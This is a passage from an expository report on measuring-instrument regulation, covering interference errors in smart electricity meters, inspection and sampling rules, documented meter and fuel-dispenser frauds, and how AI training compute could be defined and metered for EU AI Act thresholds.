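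Two experiments support the general explanation. When the Twente team added a choke, a coil that slows changes in current, the current's rate of rise at 90° fell from 0.67 to 0.086 amperes per microsecond and the largest error fell from 64% to under 3%. Later, *Improving Static Energy Meter Robustness Against Conducted EMI with an Analog Low-Pass Filter* (2024) reported that a simple filter between the sensor and amplifier reduced errors from 1,632% to below 2.5%. The filter removes the fast components of the current before they reach the amplifier. This barely reduces accuracy if the voltage is a clean sine wave, because only the 50 Hz part of the current then transfers net energy.

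Neither experiment explains why the Hall meters read low.

### Why approval had not found the fault

Expatica's *750,000 smart energy meters may give wrong readings* quotes Leferink as saying that the tested meters were certified and met all legal requirements. EURAMET is the association of Europe's national metrology institutes. Its *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* likewise states that the meters with errors of hundreds of percent had passed inspection under the Measuring Instruments Directive.

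The European meter standard of 2006, the EN 50470 series, built on international standards from 2003, according to the Dutch testing company NMi (2021), which is unrelated to Australia's NMI. Complaints about solar inverters later led to two texts on interference between 2 and 150 kHz: a technical report in 2012 and the test standard IEC 61000-4-19 in 2014. But their tests use smooth waves, such as a single frequency added to the mains. A dimmer's pulse contains many frequencies that combine at one instant into a steep edge. A laboratory that injects these frequencies one after another never produces that edge, even if it covers the whole range. WELMEC's interim measure of 2022, which added a test for frequencies up to 150 kHz, may therefore not have been enough.

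### How often it happens in homes

The University of Twente announced Leferink's estimate that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters. The estimate counts suspect meters, which misread only when a household runs equipment that produces the kind of pulse that causes errors.

The industry mainly objected that households don't create the conditions used in the tests. ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, pointed out in *Messgenauigkeit Smart Meter* (2017) that the lamps were labelled as non-dimmable and that the interference was many times what European rules allow. It compared the experiment to overloading a car until the axle breaks. *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017), by the British trade association BEAMA, reports that ESMIG, which represents Europe's meter industry, argued that such conditions would not arise in any imaginable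 normal household. BEAMA added in March 2017 that no meter in Great Britain's smart-meter programme contained a Rogowski coil or Hall sensor.

ZVEI also reported that its members could not reproduce the errors, and that Germany's PTB had reacted critically. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, did reproduce them. It writes in *Slimme energiemeters in huis correct en nauwkeurig* that it heard of the results in late 2015 and repeated the test with the university and VSL, the Dutch metrology institute. The repeat test confirmed that extreme conditions can cause false readings. The failure of ZVEI's members to reproduce the errors is therefore weak evidence against them, especially since some meter designs are immune.

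The operators then looked for errors in homes. In 2016, energy suppliers passed on a few dozen unexplained cases from more than eight million households. Netbeheer Nederland found no faulty meters and found a plausible cause for every case but one, which was still under investigation. The causes included electric heaters, a larger family, a broken sauna and a pond pump.

A television programme later collected 2,934 complaints about higher consumption after a smart meter was installed. The Dutch economics minister Wiebes reported the outcome in November 2017 in reply to the MP Agnes Mulder (*Vragen van het lid Agnes Mulder (CDA) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*). Operators had followed up 2,500 complaints and taken special measurements in 79 cases. They found no smart meter outside its permissible error, though they replaced two older meters with technical defects. The minister still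 wanted to rule out large errors in practice, and VSL was to investigate further.

This is evidence that gross overbilling was not widespread among the people who complained, but it is weaker evidence about meters in general. Even if the 79 cases had been a random sample of unexplained complaints, finding no faults would be compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 3.7%. A measurement can also detect an error only if the appliance causing it is running. And customers whose meters read low have no reason to complain, so nobody was looking for the low readings that the Hall meters showed.

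The objection that the test loads were unrealistic became harder to maintain in 2019, when Ten Have, Hartman and colleagues reported huge errors with a water pump and speed regulators intended for such pumps in *Misreadings of Static Energy Meters due to Conducted EMI caused by Fast Changing Current*. Attributing a meter reading to a pond pump is therefore less reassuring, because a pump can both use electricity and disturb the meter. In the same year, *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors to changes in non-sinusoidal load conditions* described readings that ranged from five times the true energy to almost nothing as the dimmer's settings changed, though the paper acknowledged that its loads were perhaps not typical of households.

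### The European follow-up

The joint European project MeterEMI ran from 1 May 2018 to 30 April 2021 (ERA-LEARN, *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters*). Its researchers recorded currents where real buildings connect to the grid, including homes with solar panels, a site with vehicle chargers, a swimming pool, an ice cream parlour and a livestock farm.

In *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) then used amplifiers to reproduce these currents in the laboratory. They tested 16 meters from ten manufacturers and six countries, which utilities had introduced between 2008 and 2019. The reference was a calibrated digital system with an uncertainty below 0.2%, which settles any remaining doubt about the Ferraris meter.

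Several currents recorded on site caused errors of several hundred percent, even in meters that had passed IEC 61000-4-19. In some tests, a meter registered nothing for half an hour. Meters with Rogowski coils were among the more sensitive. But some of them had no serious errors, and some meters with other sensors did, so an authority could not have solved the problem by banning one kind of sensor.

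Van den Brom and colleagues accept that the dimmed lamps were "a rather extreme and hypothetical situation". They found that single appliances generally caused larger errors than the currents recorded on site, where other equipment reduces the effect. The largest errors, up to 2,500%, occurred with small loads. A 29-watt load with that error would register as about 750 watts. If the home also had 500 watts of ordinary load and the meter added the same excess, the total reading would be 137% too high.

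These results show that approved meters can fail on currents that occur in real buildings, but not how often bills are wrong, because the researchers deliberately selected recordings likely to cause errors. Measuring how often bills are wrong would require a reference meter beside the billing meter in a random sample of homes for several months. EURAMET's *EMPIR project provides metrology to underpin confidence in adoption of smart electricity meters* describes the project's published design for a portable reference meter, which is intended for settling disputes but could also be used for this study.

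The researchers reduced the recorded pulses to shapes made of a few straight lines, which a standard for future type tests could specify in a few numbers. These mostly caused errors similar to the originals. However, one meter failed on a simplified pulse with both polarities, although the original pulse had not disturbed it. Testing with simplified pulses can evidently reveal faults that the originals would miss, and presumably the reverse.

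### Changes to the standards

The formal rules changed slowly. New editions of the international meter standards appeared in 2020, according to Transformers Magazine's *Standardization developments for electricity metering equipment*, and a new European edition, EN 50470-3:2022, followed two years later. The old edition's listing as a harmonised standard expired in February 2023, but manufacturers could keep using it until the new edition superseded it in April 2025 (NMi, *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters*, 2025), more than nine years after the Dutch operators had heard of the fault.

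The new edition may not close the gap. EURAMET reported that the project had led to prototype test procedures and discussions in the European standards committee, but binding tests were only "expected". NMi mentions a longer list of tests and an added safety standard, but not steep current pulses.

Certificates issued under the old standard keep their full ten-year term, so one from early 2025 can cover new meters until early 2035. If the manufacturer changes only the software, NMi assesses only the software against the new standard. A design that is susceptible to interference can therefore receive a revised certificate without undergoing any newer interference test.

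### What a passed test covers

An examiner who certifies a meter after a few dozen tests assumes that it behaves similarly in the conditions between and around them. This assumption is reasonable for gradual effects such as temperature, but it fails for saturation, because an amplifier can work perfectly up to a limit and produce large errors just beyond it. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on which test signals the examiner chooses, and an examiner choosing test workloads for a chip counter would have the same difficulty. Publishing the signals in advance makes this difficulty worse, since even an honest manufacturer will tend to spend its effort on the tests it knows the meter must pass.

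Van den Brom and colleagues recommend that laboratories focus their tests on current pulses with a high peak, a steep rise and a high ratio of peak to average (root-mean-square) current, and that researchers keep recording real currents so that the standards can be updated. This should catch more faults, but somebody still has to notice each problem before a test for it can be added.

Examining the design can go further than testing the meter. A filter in front of the amplifier limits how steep a signal the amplifier receives, whatever appliance produced it. By comparing the filter's limits with the amplifier's, an examiner could rule out saturation for a range of pulses, including ones no laboratory has recorded. Manufacturers already have to include the circuit plans in their technical file.

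## Inspections and fraud in the field

Type approval and verification happen before anyone relies on an instrument. National inspectors do the later checks, and several authorities publish how many instruments fail.

### Failure rates at inspection

The German figures below are from Biehl, Çakmak and colleagues' *Jahresbericht 2024*, the annual report of the measurement authority in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The Canadian figures are from Measurement Canada's *Device inspections and measurement compliance rates*, and the Swiss figures are from Kanton Zug's *Fakten und Zahlen* (2025).

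| Place and year | Instruments | Number tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland-Palatinate, 2024 | Petrol and diesel dispensers | 7,030 | 1.8% |
| | Dispensers for natural gas and liquefied gas | 339 | 6.8% |
| | Trade scales up to 50 kg | 10,666 | 6.0% |
| | Trade scales over 50 kg | 3,262 | 4.9% |
| Canada, 2025 | Devices in petrol retailing | 135,771 | 3% |
| | Devices in food retailing | 44,107 | 3% |
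| | Devices in petrol wholesaling | 5,231 | 13% |
| Canton of Zug, 2024 | All kinds together | 1,025 | 5.2% |

None of these rates comes from a random sample. Canada requires inspection of retail devices at fixed intervals, and most of the German and Swiss instruments were probably due for verification too. An owner who knows an inspection is coming can have the scale serviced first, so the rates may understate how many instruments are wrong on an ordinary day.

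Inspection failure rates may overstate how often instruments measure inaccurately, because an instrument can fail for other reasons. Rhineland-Palatinate opened 13 cases in 2024 about instruments already on the market. Biehl and colleagues record formal defects, meaning faults in the approval procedure, in eight of them and inaccurate measurement in only two. One of the formal cases covered 317 vehicle charging stations across the EU.

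Most failures seem to have innocent causes. A 3% failure rate among Canada's retail petrol devices would mean about 4,000 failures, but Measurement Canada issued only 693 notices of non-compliance for inaccurate devices of every kind in 2025. In most cases the owner quickly corrected the error. The agency imposed 54 fines, all on owners who had ignored a warning letter.

Inspections prompted by complaints should be analysed separately, because a customer has already singled out the meter as suspicious. In Rhineland-Palatinate, a consumer who doubts a meter can request a special test. The state has more than 3.5 million utility meters, and its recognised test centres carried out 228 of these tests in 2024, including 186 on water meters. Even with the test results, nobody could calculate a general failure rate from such a sample.

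### How a sample decides for a whole batch

Utility meters are the only group that authorities check by random sampling, because removing every household meter for a test would cost too much. OIML's *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017) describes a procedure for countries without their own rules.

The utility first forms a lot, a batch of meters expected to age alike. The meters must share a manufacturer, type, accuracy class and approval number, and their years of production or last verification may differ by at most one year. Each meter in the lot must be equally likely to be selected. The verification body draws the sample itself or directly supervises the draw, and nobody may repair or adjust the selected meters before the test.

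| Meters in the lot | Sample | Most faulty meters allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,200 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,201 to 3,200 | 80 | 3 |
| 3,201 to 10,000 | 125 | 5 |
| 10,001 to 35,000 | 200 | 10 |

If the sample passes, every meter in the lot gets an extension of half the original verification period, unless national law sets a different one. For an eight-year period, the extension would be four years. If the sample fails, the utility must take the whole lot out of service before the current period ends.

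The sampling plan is designed so that a lot with 8% faulty meters has no more than about a 10% chance of passing. For a lot of 10,000 meters, the chance is about 6%. But a lot of that size with 4% faulty meters passes about 62% of the time, which would leave about 400 faulty meters in homes for another four years. OIML calls the choice of limit "a purely political decision on the level of consumer protection". A stricter limit needs larger samples, and at some point sampling may save the utility little work compared with testing every meter.

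For gas meters, OIML proposes a tighter limit in the sample test than in service, which leaves a little room for further ageing. A class 1.5 meter must stay within 2.75% in its main range in the test, and 3% in service.

In 2024, test centres in Rhineland-Palatinate examined 13,470 meters sampled from lots totalling 190,754, or about one meter in 14. *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook 3.7* describes a British sampling scheme for domestic gas and electricity meters. The *Amtsblatt für das Eichwesen* (2025), the gazette of the Austrian metrology authority BEV, contains notices extending the re-verification deadlines of named utilities' meters. In *A Contemplation on Electricity Meters In-Service Surveillance Assisted by Remote Error Monitoring*, Nakutis and Kaškonas (2020) suggest monitoring meters' errors remotely between samples so that a utility notices a failing batch sooner.

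Sampling is a good check on ageing but a poor one on tampering. OIML's procedure allows the tester to substitute a spare for a sampled meter before any measurement if the meter's protective mark is damaged. Replacements for damaged marks, external damage and missing meters together may not exceed 6% of the sample, and the application fails if the utility cannot complete the sample within the rules. Within that limit, the tester can exclude the meters most likely to show fraud. The electrical test also uses a simple load at nominal voltage, so it would not reproduce the interference errors found at Twente.

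### Chips in Indian fuel dispensers

In late April 2017, police in Lucknow, Uttar Pradesh, India, acted on a tip-off about an electrician who had been installing remote-controlled chips in fuel dispensers. A customer who paid for a litre from one of these dispensers received about 940 ml, according to domain-b's *UP police bust petrol pump scam with pan-India link* (2017). This 6% shortfall is 12 times the error the EU allows for an ordinary dispenser.

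An officer told Business Standard that the electrician's information led police to seven stations, all of which were using the chip. Police recovered 15 chips and 29 remote controls. The 23 people they arrested included four owners, nine managers and nine salesmen, according to Scroll.in's *At least 23 people arrested for petrol pump fraud in Lucknow*.

The police credited the informant with the discovery and did not mention a broken seal or an event log. Staff could switch the chip off by remote control when an inspector arrived, so an accuracy test might well have missed it. To be sure of finding the chip, an inspector would have had to open the dispenser and recognise a part that did not belong there.

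The fraud paid for itself quickly. The Week reports that a chip cost about 30,000 rupees and installation up to 10,000, and that one pump sold an average of 10,000 litres a day. At an assumed 70 rupees a litre, a 6% shortfall on those sales is worth 42,000 rupees a day, more than the chip and installation combined. Scroll.in reports a price of only 3,000 rupees.

It is much harder to say how common the chips were. A senior officer told The Week that, on preliminary evidence, 80% of the state's pumps had one. But the police had started from a seller's information about his own customers, so finding chips at all seven of the stations they checked that way is almost no evidence about the rest. According to Governance Now's *UP petrol pumps to be re-examined* (2017), the petroleum minister then announced that officials would re-examine every station in the state and make random surprise checks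 across India. Random checks are the right way to estimate the share of pumps with chips, provided that the inspectors look inside the dispensers.

An annex to a government reply in the Lok Sabha (2018), the lower house of the Indian parliament, gives the number of inspections in each state and the number of dealers who lost their contracts for manipulating dispensers. Andhra Pradesh alone had 38,269 inspections in three and a half years. The table puts all inspections in one column, so it does not distinguish surprise checks from raids on suspects.

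### Reprogrammed meters in Puerto Rico

In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread power theft that it linked to its new smart meters. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) obtained the alert that the FBI sent to industry and police in May 2010. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were changing the meters' settings for cash, without adding any parts. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one.

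The people who altered the meters connected a laptop to the optical port that technicians use for diagnosis and changed the settings for recording consumption. An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50% to 75%. The FBI noted that the method left the meter "physically intact", so a wire seal on the housing would not have revealed the tampering. OIML's example of an optical port includes a sealed switch, which would at least have left a trace.

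An event log might also have recorded the changes, but someone would have had to read it, and the utility's own staff were among those with the passwords. Security analysts at InGuardians told KrebsOnSecurity that some meters passed their access code unencrypted from one internal component to another. An outsider could obtain the code this way without an insider's help.

Some customers used a cruder method, placing a strong magnet on the meter to stop it recording. They did this at night, when the air conditioning was running, and removed the magnet during working hours, when a technician might visit.

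The utility's spot check found that about 10% of the meters had been altered. The FBI did not explain in its alert how the utility chose the meters, so the 10% could apply to the whole island or only to suspicious districts. The FBI also estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year. If 10% of customers underpaid by 50% to 75%, and those customers were of average size, the utility would have lost 5% to 7.5% of its proper revenue. A loss of $400 million would then imply proper revenue of $5.3 billion to $8 billion. That is more than Puerto Rico's public power company usually took in a year at that time, so either large commercial customers accounted for much of the theft or the estimate was too high.

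A utility can look for electricity theft without trusting any customer's meter. It can install its own meter at the transformer that supplies a street and compare the total with the sum of the household readings. Some of the difference is ordinary loss in the cables, but a sudden increase is a good reason to inspect.

### Brazil's signed fuel dispensers

Brazilian inspectors have faced large-scale electronic fraud in fuel dispensers. J1 Diário reports that Inmetro, the national metrology institute, takes action in about 20,000 cases a year, even though evidence of such fraud is hard to obtain. In one common form, electronics added between the flow sensor and the calculator make the display show more fuel than the customer receives.

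Inmetro responded with a device in the pump that reads the optical sensor that measures the fuel and digitally signs the result. A driver can receive the signed reading by Bluetooth and check with a phone app whether anyone altered it between the sensor and the display.

Brazil certifies the keys through a dedicated chain of digital certificates for measuring instruments, known as OM-BR, and accredited certification authorities must follow a signature format that Inmetro prescribes. Someone who installed a new key to cheat would therefore also need a certificate for it.

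The timetable has been slow:

- In December 2016, Inmetro issued Ordinance 559, which contained the new technical rules. Under Inmetro (2016), electronic dispensers approved under the old rules of 1985 had to leave service by deadlines that depended on their year of manufacture.
- Since 1 July 2022, all new dispensers made in Brazil have had to sign their measurements, according to Semadesc, a department of the state government of Mato Grosso do Sul.
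- In November 2023, Inmetro amended the deadlines for existing dispensers. Those made in or before 2004 now have until 2029.

After its deadline, a pump can be verified again only if the owner has had it adapted. The company that obtained the original approval must first get Inmetro's authorisation for the adaptation, and an official must verify the pump before it goes back into use. Semadesc says the transition does not force owners to replace pumps, except when fraud is proven or a pump is obsolete. In practice this holds only until the deadline, because a station cannot keep using a pump that cannot pass verification.

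Inmetro agreed a 15-year replacement schedule with station owners and pump manufacturers to limit their costs, officials explained in O Taboanense's *Bombas de combustíveis terão certificação digital a partir de dezembro*. One official expected safer pumps to attract customers, which may persuade honest owners to replace theirs early. Replacing pumps by age is fair to investors, but owners who cheat have good reason to keep an old pump for as long as the law allows, so the pumps most useful for fraud stay in place longest.

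Inmetro (2025) still lists the 2022 ordinance as the rule for fuel dispensers, but its effect on fraud is not yet established. The figure of 20,000 cases is a poor baseline because it depends on how hard inspectors look. Signatures could also raise the figure at first by making fraud easier to prove. A better test would send undercover buyers to randomly chosen stations and compare deliveries from signed and unsigned pumps.

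As with German vehicle chargers, the signature does not protect against a sensor that counts too fast. It also gives little protection at a station whose customers never open the app, unless inspectors check the signatures.

### Fraud that inspectors never see

Every fraud figure above counts only detected cases. Estimating the true number also requires the detection rate, which nobody knows. If authorities detect 100 cases, the true total could be 200 if they catch half of all cases, or 10,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

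Routine inspections can miss this kind of fraud because staff could remove or switch off both the chip and the magnet. If 5% of a country's dispensers contained a chip that staff turned off for every inspection, a 97% pass rate would not change. The published rates are therefore decent evidence about wear and neglect but weak evidence about deliberate fraud.

The cases that were discovered are also unrepresentative. The Lucknow electrician had many customers, any of whom could have talked, and the Puerto Rican sellers trained others. A manufacturer that hid a fraud in its own software would need far fewer accomplices, and its meters would have intact seals and the correct version number.

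### Volkswagen and the recognised test

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen used engine software in its diesel cars to cheat the laboratory test on which authorities based their approval. In this test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed speed pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in September 2015 that the software detected the test from the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

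Nobody had altered these cars after approval. The cheating function was part of the approved type, so conformity checks could not find it. The same checks could not find a hidden function in a class C meter either.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel models in the United States with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The council had expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The results, published in May 2014, showed that on the road one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third model, a BMW, mostly met it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

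The difference between road and laboratory emissions was strong evidence that something was wrong, but it did not identify the cause. The European Commission's own researchers had measured high road emissions from diesel cars by 2011 without discovering the software. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and offered a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions, and US authorities then withheld approval for the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the university's results. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

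The EU then changed vehicle approval in several ways, including by requiring an emissions test on public roads for new car types from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2019. The Commission had begun work on this test in 2011, before the scandal added a good deal of pressure. The first version allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later versions lowered this multiple. A road test varies with traffic, weather and route, which makes it much harder for software to recognise than a fixed pattern on rollers.

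Since 2016, manufacturers have also had to describe to the approval authority any strategy that changes the emission controls under particular conditions. A dishonest manufacturer could leave one out, so a further regulation, which has applied since September 2020, gives authorities access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. It also lets the Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

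The same regulation requires each member state to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. A country with 2.8 million registrations must therefore carry out at least 70 tests. That is far fewer than the 7,030 dispensers tested in one German state, but testing a single car can reveal a function shared by every car with the same software, while wear in a dispenser usually affects only one station.

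## How computation is defined and how accurately chips count it

An inspector can test a fuel dispenser by running ten litres into a calibrated measure and comparing the volume with the display. This works because everyone agrees on what a litre is. Inspectors cannot test a compute meter this way until the law defines what it must measure, and "computation" could mean at least four quantities.

| Possible measurand | What the meter needs | Main difficulty |
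|---|---|---|
| Operations executed | A count from the chip's arithmetic units | The count includes work that a better program would avoid |
| Operations the model requires | The model's architecture and the amount of training data | A counter on the chip has neither |
| Chip-hours | A clock and a record of which chips were in use | A busy chip and a half-idle one give the same reading |
| Energy | An electricity meter | The energy per operation varies with the chip, the program and the data |

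Chip-hours and energy are the easiest to measure, because time and energy already have national standards, but converting them into operations is difficult. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. At that peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take 2.8 million chip-hours and about 2 GWh. If training runs at 40% of peak speed while the chips still draw full power, the same work takes 7 million chip-hours and 4.9 GWh. An electricity meter accurate to 2% would therefore still leave the number of operations uncertain by a factor of more than two if the chips' actual speed were unknown.

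Chip-hours do give a useful upper limit on computation. A developer that used fewer than 2.8 million H100 hours cannot have done 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, however efficient its code. With 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, the threshold is 1.4 million hours.

### One matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix multiplications. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns. Each of the m × n results needs k multiplications and, by convention, k additions, so:

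operations = 2mnk

With m = 1,000 and n = k = 4,096, this comes to 33.6 billion operations. The table compares that figure with what a chip might actually do.

| How the chip does the work | Required, billions | Executed, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 8-bit numbers | 33.6 | 33.6, in half the time |
| 32-bit numbers, imitated with three lower-precision multiplications | 33.6 | 100.7 |
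| Half the weights are zero, and the chip skips them | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Half the weights are zero, and the chip multiplies them anyway | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Rows padded from 1,000 to 1,024 | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| A full training step, with recomputation | 100.7 | 134.2 |

Padding arises because chips process matrices in fixed blocks, here of 128 rows, and fill any unused rows in the last block with zeros. A matrix of 1,000 rows needs eight blocks, or 1,024 rows, which adds only 2.4% to the work. But a matrix of 130 rows needs two blocks, or 256 rows, which nearly doubles the work.

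A training step consists of one forward multiplication and two backward ones, which determine how to adjust the weights. The backward multiplications use intermediate results from the forward one. Recomputation saves memory by discarding these results and calculating them again when needed, so the chip does four multiplications instead of three.

Even the "required" column is open to argument. Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply large matrices with about an eighth fewer multiplications than the standard method, and applying his method recursively increases the saving. The EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation also includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. On a literal reading, copying a floating-point number counts as an operation, although nobody estimates training compute that way. California's definition includes integer arithmetic, but the EU's does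 not.

### What the Commission counts

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and need not include recomputation. But the hardware method relies on "utilisation", the fraction of peak speed achieved, and the guidelines do not specify whether that includes recomputation. For PaLM, a 2022 language model, Google reported utilisation of 57.8% with recomputation counted and 46.2% without, so counting it raises the total by 25%.

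Other parts of the definition depend on facts that no chip could record. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, none of it need count. Developers may also leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- failed experiments whose results they discard
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models
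- the training of a parent model from which they distil a smaller one.

Even a perfect counter of executed operations would therefore not produce the legal figure. Someone would still have to use the developer's own records to determine which of the chip's jobs count toward that figure, and a better counter would not make those records more reliable.

The second method in the guidelines starts from the model's architecture. For some large models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word), the formula is:

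training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the three multiplications in a training step, each of which takes two operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, in about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100 for this work.

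| Method | Estimate, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate from all parameters misuses the formula. The other three estimates still differ by a factor of three, and the highest is just below the EU threshold. The 50% is the utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. A developer that had measured its utilisation would get a much more accurate estimate, which is a good argument for a meter.

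The formula also omits the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones in its context. For a standard design, these add roughly:

extra share = context length ÷ (12 × model width)

The width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The share is small if the width is well above a twelfth of the context length, which is how Kaplan and colleagues stated the condition in the 2020 paper that the guidelines cite for the formula. The guidelines instead compare the *number of parameters* with a twelfth of the context length. This seems to be a mistake, since practically every language model passes that test. With a context of 8,192 tokens, a model 16,384 values wide would need about 4% more operations than the formula gives, and with 131,072 tokens it would need about 67% more. Developers usually use such long contexts for only a small part of training, so the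 effect on a whole run is normally much smaller.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the hardware method with one based on the number of parameters. It notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standardised methods are needed.

### How well chips count

In the basic accuracy test for a counter, an engineer runs a matrix multiplication of known size many times, reads the counter before and after each run, and compares the increase with the expected 2mnk operations. The average difference is the systematic error, and the spread between runs shows the repeatability.

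An engineer first has to convert counted events into operations. On Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, performance engineers counted matrix instructions and multiplied by 512. On the H100, one matrix instruction for 16-bit numbers can perform from 16,384 to 524,288 operations, depending on the block size the program uses. A meter that counted these instructions without weighting them by size could be wrong by a factor of up to 32.

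Few tests have compared operation counters on current AI chips with known totals, and chip makers do not usually state a maximum error for these counters. The best evidence on how such counters fail comes from ordinary processors. In 2013, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore compared counter readings with known totals on 11 x86 processor designs, the family used in most PCs and servers. Counts that should have been exact, such as the number of completed instructions, varied from run to run and were too high, even under strictly controlled conditions. Only a few events were counted consistently enough to use without correction.

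On Intel's Sandy Bridge processors of 2011, a floating-point instruction that had to wait for data from memory could be issued, and counted, more than once. The same calculation therefore gave a higher reading when its data arrived slowly. Haswell, the next major design, had no usable floating-point counter. This is an inconvenience for debugging, but regulators who relied on the counter would have had nothing to measure with until Intel restored it.

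For AI chips, the closest study concerns energy. In 2024, Yang, Adamek and Armour examined the built-in power sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time. If a chip drew 700 watts for a quarter of each measuring cycle and 100 watts for the rest, its true average would be 250 watts, but a sensor that always sampled the same quarter could report 700 or 100. The researchers' corrections reduced the error by an average of 35% in their test cases.

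Operation counters on current AI chips may well be exact for ordinary matrix multiplications, since counting digital events is easier than measuring a fluctuating current. But a regulator cannot set an accuracy class on that assumption. The error on the older processors varied with the workload, and it may do so on current chips too.

Three other sources of error would need their own tests. A chip with too few counter registers may count each type of event only part of the time and estimate the total from those samples. The operator controls the driver software, which can stop or reset a counter. Some arithmetic units may have no event type, so the counters would miss their work.

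### A margin of 30%

The Commission allows a margin of 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. They must document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the hardware method gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate stays within the margin if the true utilisation was anywhere between 35% and 65%, so a developer could practically guess the utilisation.

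The developer judges its own accuracy under this margin, without the comparison with a reference that a maximum permissible error involves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request the documentation and impose fines, but it would be checking one calculation with another.

In some type tests, WELMEC allows for measurement uncertainty by tightening the limit when the laboratory's equipment is less accurate. If the same rule applied to AI compute, a developer with a 30% margin of error would have to notify the Commission from 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because 1.3 times that figure is the threshold of 10²⁵. Some developers below the threshold would then have to notify unnecessarily. But a developer with a meter accurate to 2% could wait until 9.8 × 10²⁴, so an honest developer would benefit from installing one.

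### Errors across 10,000 chips

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that share the work equally. Each chip's counter has an error somewhere between −2% and +2%, with every value equally likely and no connection between chips. The standard deviation for one chip is:

2% ÷ √3 = 1.155%

Independent errors mostly cancel in a sum, so the relative standard deviation of the total is:

1.155% ÷ √10,000 = 0.012%

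An error of about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 0.012%, would hardly ever change whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Suppose instead that all the chips run the same firmware, the built-in software that controls them, and that a fault in it makes every counter read 2% low. The total is also 2% low, and adding more chips would not reduce the error. This error is about 170 times the previous standard deviation. If the meters reported 9.9 × 10²⁴, the true figure would be 1.01 × 10²⁵.

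Real errors lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two chips, the total's standard deviation for n chips becomes:

1.155% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

A correlation of only 0.01 between chips' errors raises the error in the fleet's total about tenfold, from 0.012% to 0.116%. Chips from one manufacturer have the same circuits, counter definitions and firmware, so assuming that their errors are fully independent would be naive. For a large fleet, as for a country's electricity meters, the shared part of the error matters far more than the 2% limit on each chip's error.

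If an authority checked 100 chips against a known workload, their average error would have a standard deviation of about 0.12%, so a shared bias of 2% would be obvious. Testing another 1,000 chips with the same workload would add very little. It would be much more useful to test the first 100 with different matrix sizes and number formats, because a firmware fault may affect only some sizes or formats. Separately, leaving 200 of the 10,000 chips out of the total would make it 2% low, even if every counter were perfect.

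### Is there a standard for a count?

An electricity meter's accuracy is traceable to physical standards at a national metrology institute. A sceptic might object that type approval cannot work for AI compute because a count of operations exists only inside a machine, and there is no reference FLOP to check it against.

A count needs a clear definition of one event and a test in which the number of events is known independently, but it does not need its own physical standard. Telephone companies have billed for counted and timed events for decades, and regulators have set accuracy limits for them. The *Metering and Billing Direction* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, covers calls, messages and data. In India, TRAI's *Quality of Service (Code of Practice for Metering and Billing Accuracy) Regulation* (2006) set similar limits, and the regulator's draft replacement, *Quality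 of Service (Code of Practice for Metering and Billing Accuracy) Regulations* (2023), added one for data. In the United States, NIST's *Transportation Network Measurement Systems* (2026) covers apps that calculate ride fares from satellite positioning.

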